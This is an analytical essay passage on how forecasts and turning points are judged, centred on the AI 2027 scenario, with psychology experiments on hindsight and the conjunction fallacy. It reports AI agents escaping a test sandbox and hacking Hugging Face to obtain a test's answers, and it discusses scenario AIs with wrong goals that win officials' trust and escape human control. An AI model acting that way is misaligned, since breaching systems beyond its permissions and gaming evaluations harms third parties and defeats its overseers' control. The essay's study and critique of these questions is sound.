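The three measures mostly concern programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and companies can easily train their systems to do better. The fourth, a set of unusual programming tasks that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. So September 2024 may have been a turning point for some abilities and not for others. Companies began to use more computing power to produce answers, and more trial-and-error training, at about the same time, so the researchers can't tell from the data which change caused the acceleration.

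Another difficulty, which economists don't face when they date a peak in employment, is the scale. *General capability*, a post on a forecasting forum, objects that modelling assumptions determine the size of a point on Epoch's index, as they do for IQ. Nobody knows whether the step from 125 to 130 is as large as the step from 145 to 150. This matters more for a bend than for a peak. Stretching the upper part of a scale wouldn't change which score is highest, but it could turn a straight line into a curve, or a curve into a straight line.

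People noticed the reasoning models when they came out, but they couldn't yet see that the record would keep rising faster for more than a year.

### Turning points announced in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from an isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents were trying to find the answers to a cybersecurity test. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI said on 21 July that its own models were responsible.

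Within days, people were describing the break-in as historic. OpenAI called it "unprecedented", according to Geo News' *OpenAI AI models went rogue during testing, triggering 'unprecedented' breach* (2026), which also quotes Katie Moussouris, the head of a security company, calling it a harbinger of breaches to come. In The Indian Express' *OpenAI's AI agent went 'rogue' and hacked another company*, Vlad Korsunsky, technology chief of the security company Tenable, called it a pivotal moment because it turned the AI attacker from a theoretical risk into a real one. Booth's *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (2026) reported that week that many people were calling it a "warning shot".

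These descriptions differ in how much they depend on later events. "Unprecedented" compares the break-in with the past, so people could dispute it immediately, and some did. An OpenAI employee told Booth that related incidents had been happening inside the company for a while. Matt Suiche, an engineer at another security company, told reporters that his firm's agents were already getting similar results with older models. Nobody could check the other descriptions in July, because "harbinger" and "warning shot" imply that something worse will follow, and "pivotal" implies that things will go differently from then on.

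Some experts thought the event itself had been misunderstood. "It's not gone rogue," the cybersecurity professor Alan Woodward told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*. He thought the agent had cheated to do what it was asked to do. Booth noted that the public didn't know how long the agents had run or whether they had worked together. In October, a Chinese report on AI research by Dong Jing (2026) mentioned unauthorised hacking by more than a thousand AI agents, apparently in the same episode. People judging the event in July therefore needed but lacked both basic facts about the attack, which an investigation could supply, and knowledge of its consequences, which would come only with time.

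Whether the break-in was a turning point will depend on what it changes, which may include the law. OpenAI had no legal duty to report the attack, because the state laws in California and New York cover only incidents that risk more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A member of Congress immediately called for mandatory disclosure. If legislators now lower that threshold, and records show that the break-in persuaded them, it will have been a turning point for disclosure. The OpenAI employee's remark is a reason for doubt, because if such escapes were common, another might soon have had the same effect. But the earlier escapes hadn't hit another company and then become front-page news, and the publicity may matter more than the physical event, as with the Bastille.

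In September, *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (2026) made a larger claim. Its 22 authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and senior figures at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They argue that AI systems that do AI research could help build better systems, which would do the research faster still, until years of progress took months or less. They write that such an acceleration could be the most consequential technological development in history. Olson (2026) reported the warning the same day in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*.

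The argument depends on r, the return on research effort. If r is above 1, each improvement in AI adds enough research capacity to make the next one come faster. Dong reports that the paper draws on estimates of about 1.2 to 1.9 from three areas of AI research. If AI did all the research and returns stayed in that range, progress could become ten times faster in about a year and a half. The paper also gives reasons why this might not happen, which Greek coverage by InfoCom (2026) lists as limits on hardware, tasks that are hard to automate, and diminishing returns to research.

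The paper makes a conditional claim about what full automation would do and asks governments to prepare, but it doesn't say that the explosion has begun. Its evidence that automation is under way comes from the companies. Anthropic reported that AI did 26% of its AI research and development in August with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months before. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, went further than the paper in 2026, saying that AI was reaching the "singularity", the point at which it starts to improve itself and change the world beyond prediction, according to BGR's *OpenAI Agent Launched An 'Unprecedented' Hack On Rival AI System*, which adds that many experts disagree.

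Hinton made a more modest observation on 3 October. According to Dong, he wrote that the idea of an intelligence explosion is old, but many researchers at the leading companies had only recently come to believe that one might happen soon. People can observe such a change in opinion as it happens. A survey could test Hinton's claim by asking the same researchers the same question each year.

The main check on the companies' figures since then is METR's November finding that Anthropic's progress had sped up. METR could look inside the company, so it didn't need twenty months of later test scores. Better information about the present can therefore replace some of the wait for later evidence. But according to Globaia, METR said that the public has to rely on METR's judgement far more than would be ideal, and Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities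 and safety. METR's estimate also covers only one company in October 2026. Until there are more such estimates, nobody can tell whether the faster pace will last, or whether the change had already begun months before October.

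## Whether the story form misleads writers and readers

Unlike people living through an event or forecasting it, the writer of a story knows what happens next. If that knowledge affects how they tell it, readers may conclude that one future was bound to happen, and the writer may come to believe it too.

### Foreshadowing and its remedy

In 1994, two literary critics who were old friends published books that object to foreshadowing, in which an author plants signs of a later event in an earlier scene. Gary Saul Morson, a scholar of Russian literature, wrote *Narrative and Freedom*, and Michael André Bernstein wrote *Foregone Conclusions*.

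Morson's *Prosaics and Other Provocations* (2013) uses the example of Pip in *Great Expectations*, who gives a pie to an escaped convict. An experienced reader asks what the pie will lead to. In life it might lead to nothing, but Dickens wouldn't have put it in the book for no reason. Pip brings the food because he is frightened and because the plot will need a grateful convict, which Morson calls double causation. The Chinese deliberations before the theft in AI 2027 may also have two causes.

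Bernstein was more concerned with backshadowing, his term for judging people in the past as if they should have seen what was coming. His main example is the Jews of Austria and Germany before the Holocaust, whom later writers have blamed for not leaving. Readers of AI 2027 can easily treat the Oversight Committee this way. The narrator has told readers that Agent-4 has the wrong goals, but the committee has only a memo and some odd test results. When it votes to keep using Agent-4, its members look more foolish than they would to a reader who knew only what the committee knew.

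Morson's remedy is "sideshadowing", which means showing within a scene what else could have come of it. In *A Christmas Carol*, Scrooge asks the ghost whether he is seeing what will happen or only what may happen, and the story depends on it being only what may happen. Tolstoy went further by publishing *War and Peace* in instalments without a plan for the ending, and he wrote that he did not foresee how his characters' relationships would turn out. Kokotajlo and colleagues also wrote forwards from the present, but they went through many drafts, and Morson thinks that going over a story again makes its alternatives harder to see.

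Morson also criticises historians who ask "what if?" about a single moment, such as the British cabinet's debate in May 1940 over whether to seek peace with Hitler. They treat that moment as open, then trace a single course of events from each option, as though nobody made another choice afterwards. He calls this "singularly odd" because the moment they picked is not unique. His objection applies closely to AI 2027, which splits once, in October 2027, and then follows each branch to its end. Morson would prefer a writer to show several possibilities at one moment, follow one of them to the next moment, and again show several possibilities there.

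A forecaster doesn't have to share Morson's belief that more than one future really is possible. Even if the future is already settled, nobody knows what it is, so a writer who makes one version look inevitable claims too much. The remedy is harder to apply in forecasts than in novels. Tolstoy only had to make readers feel that something else might have happened at Borodino, but a forecaster also has to say how likely the alternatives are, and psychologists have found that people judge likelihood badly when they are thinking about stories.

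### What an outcome does to earlier probabilities

In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published an experiment on hindsight bias, the tendency of people who know an outcome to overestimate how foreseeable it was. Students read a short account of the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, and estimated the probability of each of four outcomes. One group did not learn how the war ended. Four other groups of about twenty read the same account with an added sentence that stated the outcome. Each of these groups read a different outcome, so three of them received false information.

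| Outcome | Average estimate, no outcome given | Average estimate by the group given this outcome |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 34% | 57% |
| Gurkha victory | 21% | 38% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32% | 48% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12% | 27% |

Each outcome seemed more likely to people who thought it had happened. In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked people to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome, and the bias remained.

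The experiment resembles reading a scenario, because the participants learned the outcome from a writer rather than from events. But they believed that outcome had happened, whereas readers of AI 2027 know that nobody has seen 2028. The experiment is better evidence about people who judge a scenario later. If a government forms an oversight committee in 2027, many people will probably remember the forecast as more obvious than it was.

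### Why detail can be persuasive

A detailed story can never be more likely than a less detailed version of itself, because every extra event is another thing that has to happen. In 1982, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested whether professional forecasters follow this rule, and they published the results the next year in their paper on the "conjunction fallacy". They asked 115 analysts at a forecasting conference in Istanbul about events in 1983. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations. Another estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two powers would suspend relations.

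The average estimate (a geometric mean) was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and the suspension together. So the analysts thought the longer story was more than three times as likely, even though it could not happen without the shorter one. They made the same mistake about a 30% fall in American oil consumption. The group whose version included a sharp rise in prices thought it more likely than the group whose version didn't.

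No analyst saw both versions, so the experiment shows that the two sets of estimates were inconsistent but not which set was wrong. The story about Poland may have persuaded people of something far-fetched. Or the shorter description may have misled the analysts who read only about a suspension, because they could not think of a reason for one and the story supplied a reason they should have considered. Kokotajlo would say that scenarios are meant to supply such reasons.

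Philip Tetlock, who spent two decades collecting political experts' forecasts, found a related problem when people imagine several futures. *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) describes exercises in which specialists on Canada and Japan worked through detailed scenarios for those countries, including the break-up of Canada. Each possibility came to seem more likely as they spent time on it, and they did not lower their estimates for the others enough to compensate. Their probabilities for mutually exclusive outcomes added up to more than 100%. For example, someone might give 45% to Canada staying as it is, 40% to looser ties between the provinces and 35% to a break-up, for a total of 120%.

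The experts most open to different points of view, whom Tetlock called foxes, were the most susceptible, although they had usually been the better forecasters in his other tests. This complicates Morson and Bernstein's case for sideshadowing, because the exercise was a form of it. Showing people more alternatives corrects the impression that only one future is possible, but it can also lead them to find too many of them likely. They also need to make the probabilities add up to 100%, which nothing in a story requires.

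### Looking back from the future

Kokotajlo's case for writing scenarios implies that people think of more when they treat a future event as though it had happened. Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington tested something close to this in their 1989 paper *Back to the Future*. They pointed out that earlier researchers had varied time and certainty together, since past events are certain and future events usually aren't. Mitchell and her colleagues varied the two separately by asking people to explain events that were set in the past or the future and described either as certain or as only possible.

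People gave more reasons, and more concrete ones, for an event they took as certain, and it mattered little whether they were looking forwards or backwards. If this holds for scenarios, AI 2027 would gain nothing from a narrator who looks back from 2050, and its present tense doesn't make it more cautious, because the narrator still says flatly that things happen.

The psychologist Gary Klein later cited this paper in support of the "premortem", an exercise in which a team imagines that its project has failed and explains why. He wrote that imagining an event has already occurred makes people 30% better at correctly identifying the reasons for future outcomes. But the experiment measured the number and type of reasons people gave, and could not show whether they were correct.

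### Asking a language model for a story

In mid-2023 the economists Pham and Cunningham tested the same idea on versions of ChatGPT whose training data ended in September 2021, asking them about 2022 (*ChatGPT Can Predict the Future when it Tells Stories*, 2024). They either asked directly who was most likely to win an Oscar or asked for a scene in which a family watches the ceremony and the presenter announces the winner. Two research assistants put each request to the model fifty times. The table shows how often GPT-4, the better model, named the real winner.

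| Award | Direct question | Story |
|---|---|---|
| Best Actor | 19% | 97% |
| Best Supporting Actor | 25% | 100% |
| Best Actress | 13% | 42% |
| Best Supporting Actress | 35% | 99% |
| Best Picture | 2% | 18% |

These differences are large, but much of the gap comes from refusals. Asked directly about Best Actor, GPT-4 declined to choose in almost half of the trials and named several people in another 26%. It gave a single name in only 26 of 100 trials, and in 19 of those (73%) it named Will Smith, who won. Its single answers were therefore already mostly right, and the story mainly made it give one more often. The Best Actress results are better evidence that the story itself helped, because GPT-4, when asked directly, picked the winner in only about a fifth of the trials in which it didn't refuse.

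All hundred trials also concern the same ceremony, so a model that favours Will Smith will be right nearly every time, whether or not it is good at forecasting in general.

The results for inflation were weaker. GPT-4 refused to forecast inflation when asked directly. When the economists asked it to write a speech by Jerome Powell, then head of the US central bank, the spread of its monthly figures always included what consumers had expected, but matched actual inflation less well. When the speaker was an unnamed professor instead, the figures were mostly wrong. Telling the model that Russia had invaded Ukraine made the figures in the Powell speech less accurate, even though the invasion was real and helped push prices up.

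A larger test, reported in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025), had the opposite result. Lu gave twelve newer models 464 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, along with summaries of the news available at the time. In the story version, Lu asked for a script, set on the day the answer became known, in which Tetlock and the election forecaster Nate Silver discuss the result. Lu scored the forecasts with the Brier score, the average of (*f* − *o*)², where *f* is the probability given and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25.

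Most models did worse with the story. The score of OpenAI's o3, the best at direct forecasting, worsened from 0.135 to 0.199, and GPT-4.1's worsened from 0.154 to 0.184. One of Alibaba's Qwen models did better, but by less than the margin of error. Lu's script may have been especially bad for forecasting because it insisted that the two experts are never wrong, which gives them little reason to choose a moderate probability such as 60%. Without that instruction, the models sometimes wrote a scene in which Silver and Tetlock regretted their mistake.

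*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) adds another reason for caution, reporting an impression that GPT-3.5 treated text about the future as fiction, writing what a person today might invent rather than predicting what somebody would really write then. Together with Lu's results, this makes it likely that the early success with the Oscars came mostly from avoiding refusals. The newest model in Lu's results dates from June 2025, so stories might work differently with 2026 systems. A model's poor forecasts in story form also don't show that people reading a story would forecast badly.

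### What AI scenarios do to their readers

Nobody seems to have published an experiment on how an AI scenario changes its readers' forecasts. Researchers could run a simple one by giving some people AI 2027, others a two-page summary of the same claims, and others nothing, then asking everyone for the probability of the same dated events. If those events included both endings and the steps leading to them, researchers could also check whether each reader's probabilities were consistent with each other.

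JD Vance, the American vice-president, told the columnist Ross Douthat in 2025 that he had read AI 2027. When asked whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, he said he didn't know, and worried that China would carry on. He may have taken that worry from the scenario, whose main plot is the race with China, but plenty of people in Washington already thought about AI that way. Nobody can tell from this anecdote whether the story changed his mind without knowing what he believed beforehand.

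### A chain of uncertain steps

Critics of AI 2027 have mostly looked at how its steps depend on one another. A review of Kokotajlo and colleagues' scenario in *Inference Magazine*, subtitled "Realistic scenario or doomsday fiction?", sets out the central chain. In March 2027, AI systems that program better than any human make research five times faster. By July, this leads to AI that does research as well as the best human, and the speedup rises to 25 times. It reaches 250 times by November and 2,000 times by April 2028.

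Each date depends on the multiplier before it. The reviewer thinks the first multiplier should be between 1.2 and 3, because researchers are short of computing power for experiments rather than people to write code. If so, everything after March, including the committee's vote, would happen later.

The reviewer also complains that a concrete story can't show how unsure its writers are. The scenario has the superhuman programmer arrive in a single month, but that date is based on Lifland's estimates of how long various obstacles will take to overcome. His 80% interval is two weeks to eighteen months for one obstacle, and one month to four years for making the system cheap and fast enough. The reviewer concludes that the scenario reads like a "backwards rationalisation" of a future its writers already expected.

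An outcome can be much more likely than any one story that leads to it. If a story has ten steps and each is 90% likely given the ones before it, the whole story has a 35% chance of happening. But other stories may end the same way, so people could be much more likely to lose control of AI than to lose it by this particular route. The low probability of the full story is an objection only to somebody who believes the whole sequence will happen, which Kokotajlo doesn't.

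Max Harms is a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone. In MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027*, he says that the most likely story is not the median forecast. People who plan a project by imagining the most plausible next step, and then the next, usually finish late because they leave out setbacks. Each setback is unlikely, but some will happen. Harms lists tariffs on chips, a war over Taiwan and the arrest of an important chief executive. Surprises can also speed things up, but he thinks not by as much as setbacks can slow them down.

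Suppose a project has eight independent stages, each with a 60% chance of taking three months and a 40% chance of taking nine. A writer who picks the more likely length at every stage will tell a story that lasts 24 months. That is the most likely single sequence, but its probability is only 0.6⁸, or 1.7%. The median number of slow stages is three, so the median project takes 42 months, which is 18 months longer than the story, even though each stage in the story has its most likely length.

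Harms says this is why AI 2027 is "unrealistically smooth". Adding a couple of strange events would make the scenario more realistic overall but less likely to come true as written, since those exact events probably won't happen. When he wrote, late 2027 was the most likely time for human-level AI on prediction sites, but their median was 2031. He expected people to look back on the scenario and call it too fast, and wished its writers had said so more prominently. Their note about later medians came seven months after publication.

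Harms also considers the race ending the only realistic one and calls the slowdown ending an exercise in hope. At the fork, however, readers see two buttons of the same size and no probabilities. Sideshadowing a single alternative in this way may suggest that the odds are about even.

### What the detail let critics find

Harms nevertheless praises the scenario and recommends reading it. His own article is some of the best evidence for writing scenarios, because he can go through this one month by month and say where he disagrees. He doubts that AI will be the president's second priority by February 2027. He expects Chinese spies to take ideas from American companies rather than risk agents on stealing a whole model. He calls it "very wrong" to give one company a lead of three months or more, and Lifland and Kokotajlo's grading later supported him on this last point.

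A summary such as "AI will probably automate AI research by 2028, and companies may lose control of it" would have given him much less to respond to. It doesn't mention spies, priorities or leads, so nobody could tell that its writer had assumed anything about them.

The reviewer in *Inference Magazine* benefited in the same way. Because AI 2027 and its supplements give the numbers of AI programmers and chips at OpenBrain, the reviewer could work out that each programmer would have only 25 chips for its experiments. That looks like a bad use of chips, and the reviewer would rather bet on a company with a sixth as many AI programmers and a fifth more chips for experiments. The reviewer also objects that the committee is "jubilant" about its advantage over China in November 2027, since governments with nuclear weapons are usually frightened by anything that might upset the balance between them.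 A list of probabilities would not have described the committee's mood, and the doubtful assumption about how governments behave might have gone unnoticed.

The reply to the critics has good evidence behind it, but that evidence is about experts with time to check. Someone reading for an hour won't divide chips by programmers. Tversky and Kahneman's experiments suggest that detail may only make the story more convincing to such a reader, and even the forecasting professionals in Istanbul were inconsistent. The story made the assumptions visible, but the reviewer could quote the wide intervals, which show the uncertainty, only because Lifland had published them in a separate supplement.

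### The October vote as a chronicle

A writer could try to get both by rewriting the decisive scene. The version below keeps the events of AI 2027 up to the night before the committee votes. It includes only what people knew at the time, and adds probabilities that someone might have assigned on each date. The days and probabilities are invented.

- **28 September 2027.** OpenBrain's safety team sends its managers a memo. Agent-4 did better on some safety research tasks after Agent-3 added random noise to it. *Chance that the memo reaches the press within a month: 25%.*
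- **8 October.** The *New York Times* publishes the memo. *Chance that the government sets up a joint committee with OpenBrain this month: 20%. Chance that it takes over the company: 5%. Chance that it does neither: 75%.*
- **19 October.** The government and OpenBrain set up a committee of ten.
- **27 October.** Some researchers ask the committee to stop using Agent-4. Others say that the evidence is inconclusive. DeepCent is about two months behind. *Chance that the committee votes tomorrow to keep using Agent-4: 50%. To stop: 30%. That it postpones the decision: 20%.*

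The table continues from the last entry. "Control" means that at the end of 2028 people can still shut down the most capable AI systems.

| The committee | What follows | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps using Agent-4 | People lose control | 25% |
| Keeps using Agent-4 | The president or the company shuts it down later, in time | 15% |
| Keeps using Agent-4 | Agent-4 does as people ask, and they keep control | 10% |
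| Stops | People keep control | 21% |
| Stops | A stolen copy or a rival's system escapes control anyway | 9% |
| Postpones | People keep control | 12% |
| Postpones | People lose control | 8% |

The seven chances add up to 100%, which guards against the mistake Tetlock's experts made. They also make it possible to measure how much the vote matters. People lose control in half of the futures in which the committee keeps using Agent-4 (25 out of 50) and in 30% of those in which it stops (9 out of 30). By these numbers, the vote matters a good deal but doesn't decide the outcome, whereas in AI 2027 the corresponding figures are in effect 100% and zero. The vote may not account for all of the 20-point difference, since a committee that stops might also have had a more cautious president behind it.

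The earlier entries show how unlikely the meeting once looked. Someone who read the memo in September and expected a committee only if the memo leaked would have put the chance of a committee existing by the end of October at 5% (25% × 20%). Since no narrator reveals what Agent-4 wants, readers have to judge the committee members by what the members know, as Bernstein would want.

But the chronicle explains almost nothing. The first row of the table records that people lose control, but not how. AI 2027 takes many pages to describe how Agent-5 wins the trust of officials until nobody is in a position to object. A reader who finds that implausible can point to the step that fails, while a reader who disagrees with "25%" can only offer another number. Working through the story might also have turned up a row that the table lacks, as the war game turned up lie detectors.

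The chronicle also reflects some hindsight, because all four dates lead to the vote, as the Paris dates led to the Bastille. A writer who thought the theft of the model was decisive would have started in February and might have left the committee out.

Scenario writers could keep the story and print a table like this at the point where it splits into two endings. They would then have to defend seven numbers as well as the endings, and some readers would treat the numbers as more exact than they are. But someone who read the Agent-4 story through to the end of the world would at least know how likely the writers thought an ending of that kind was.
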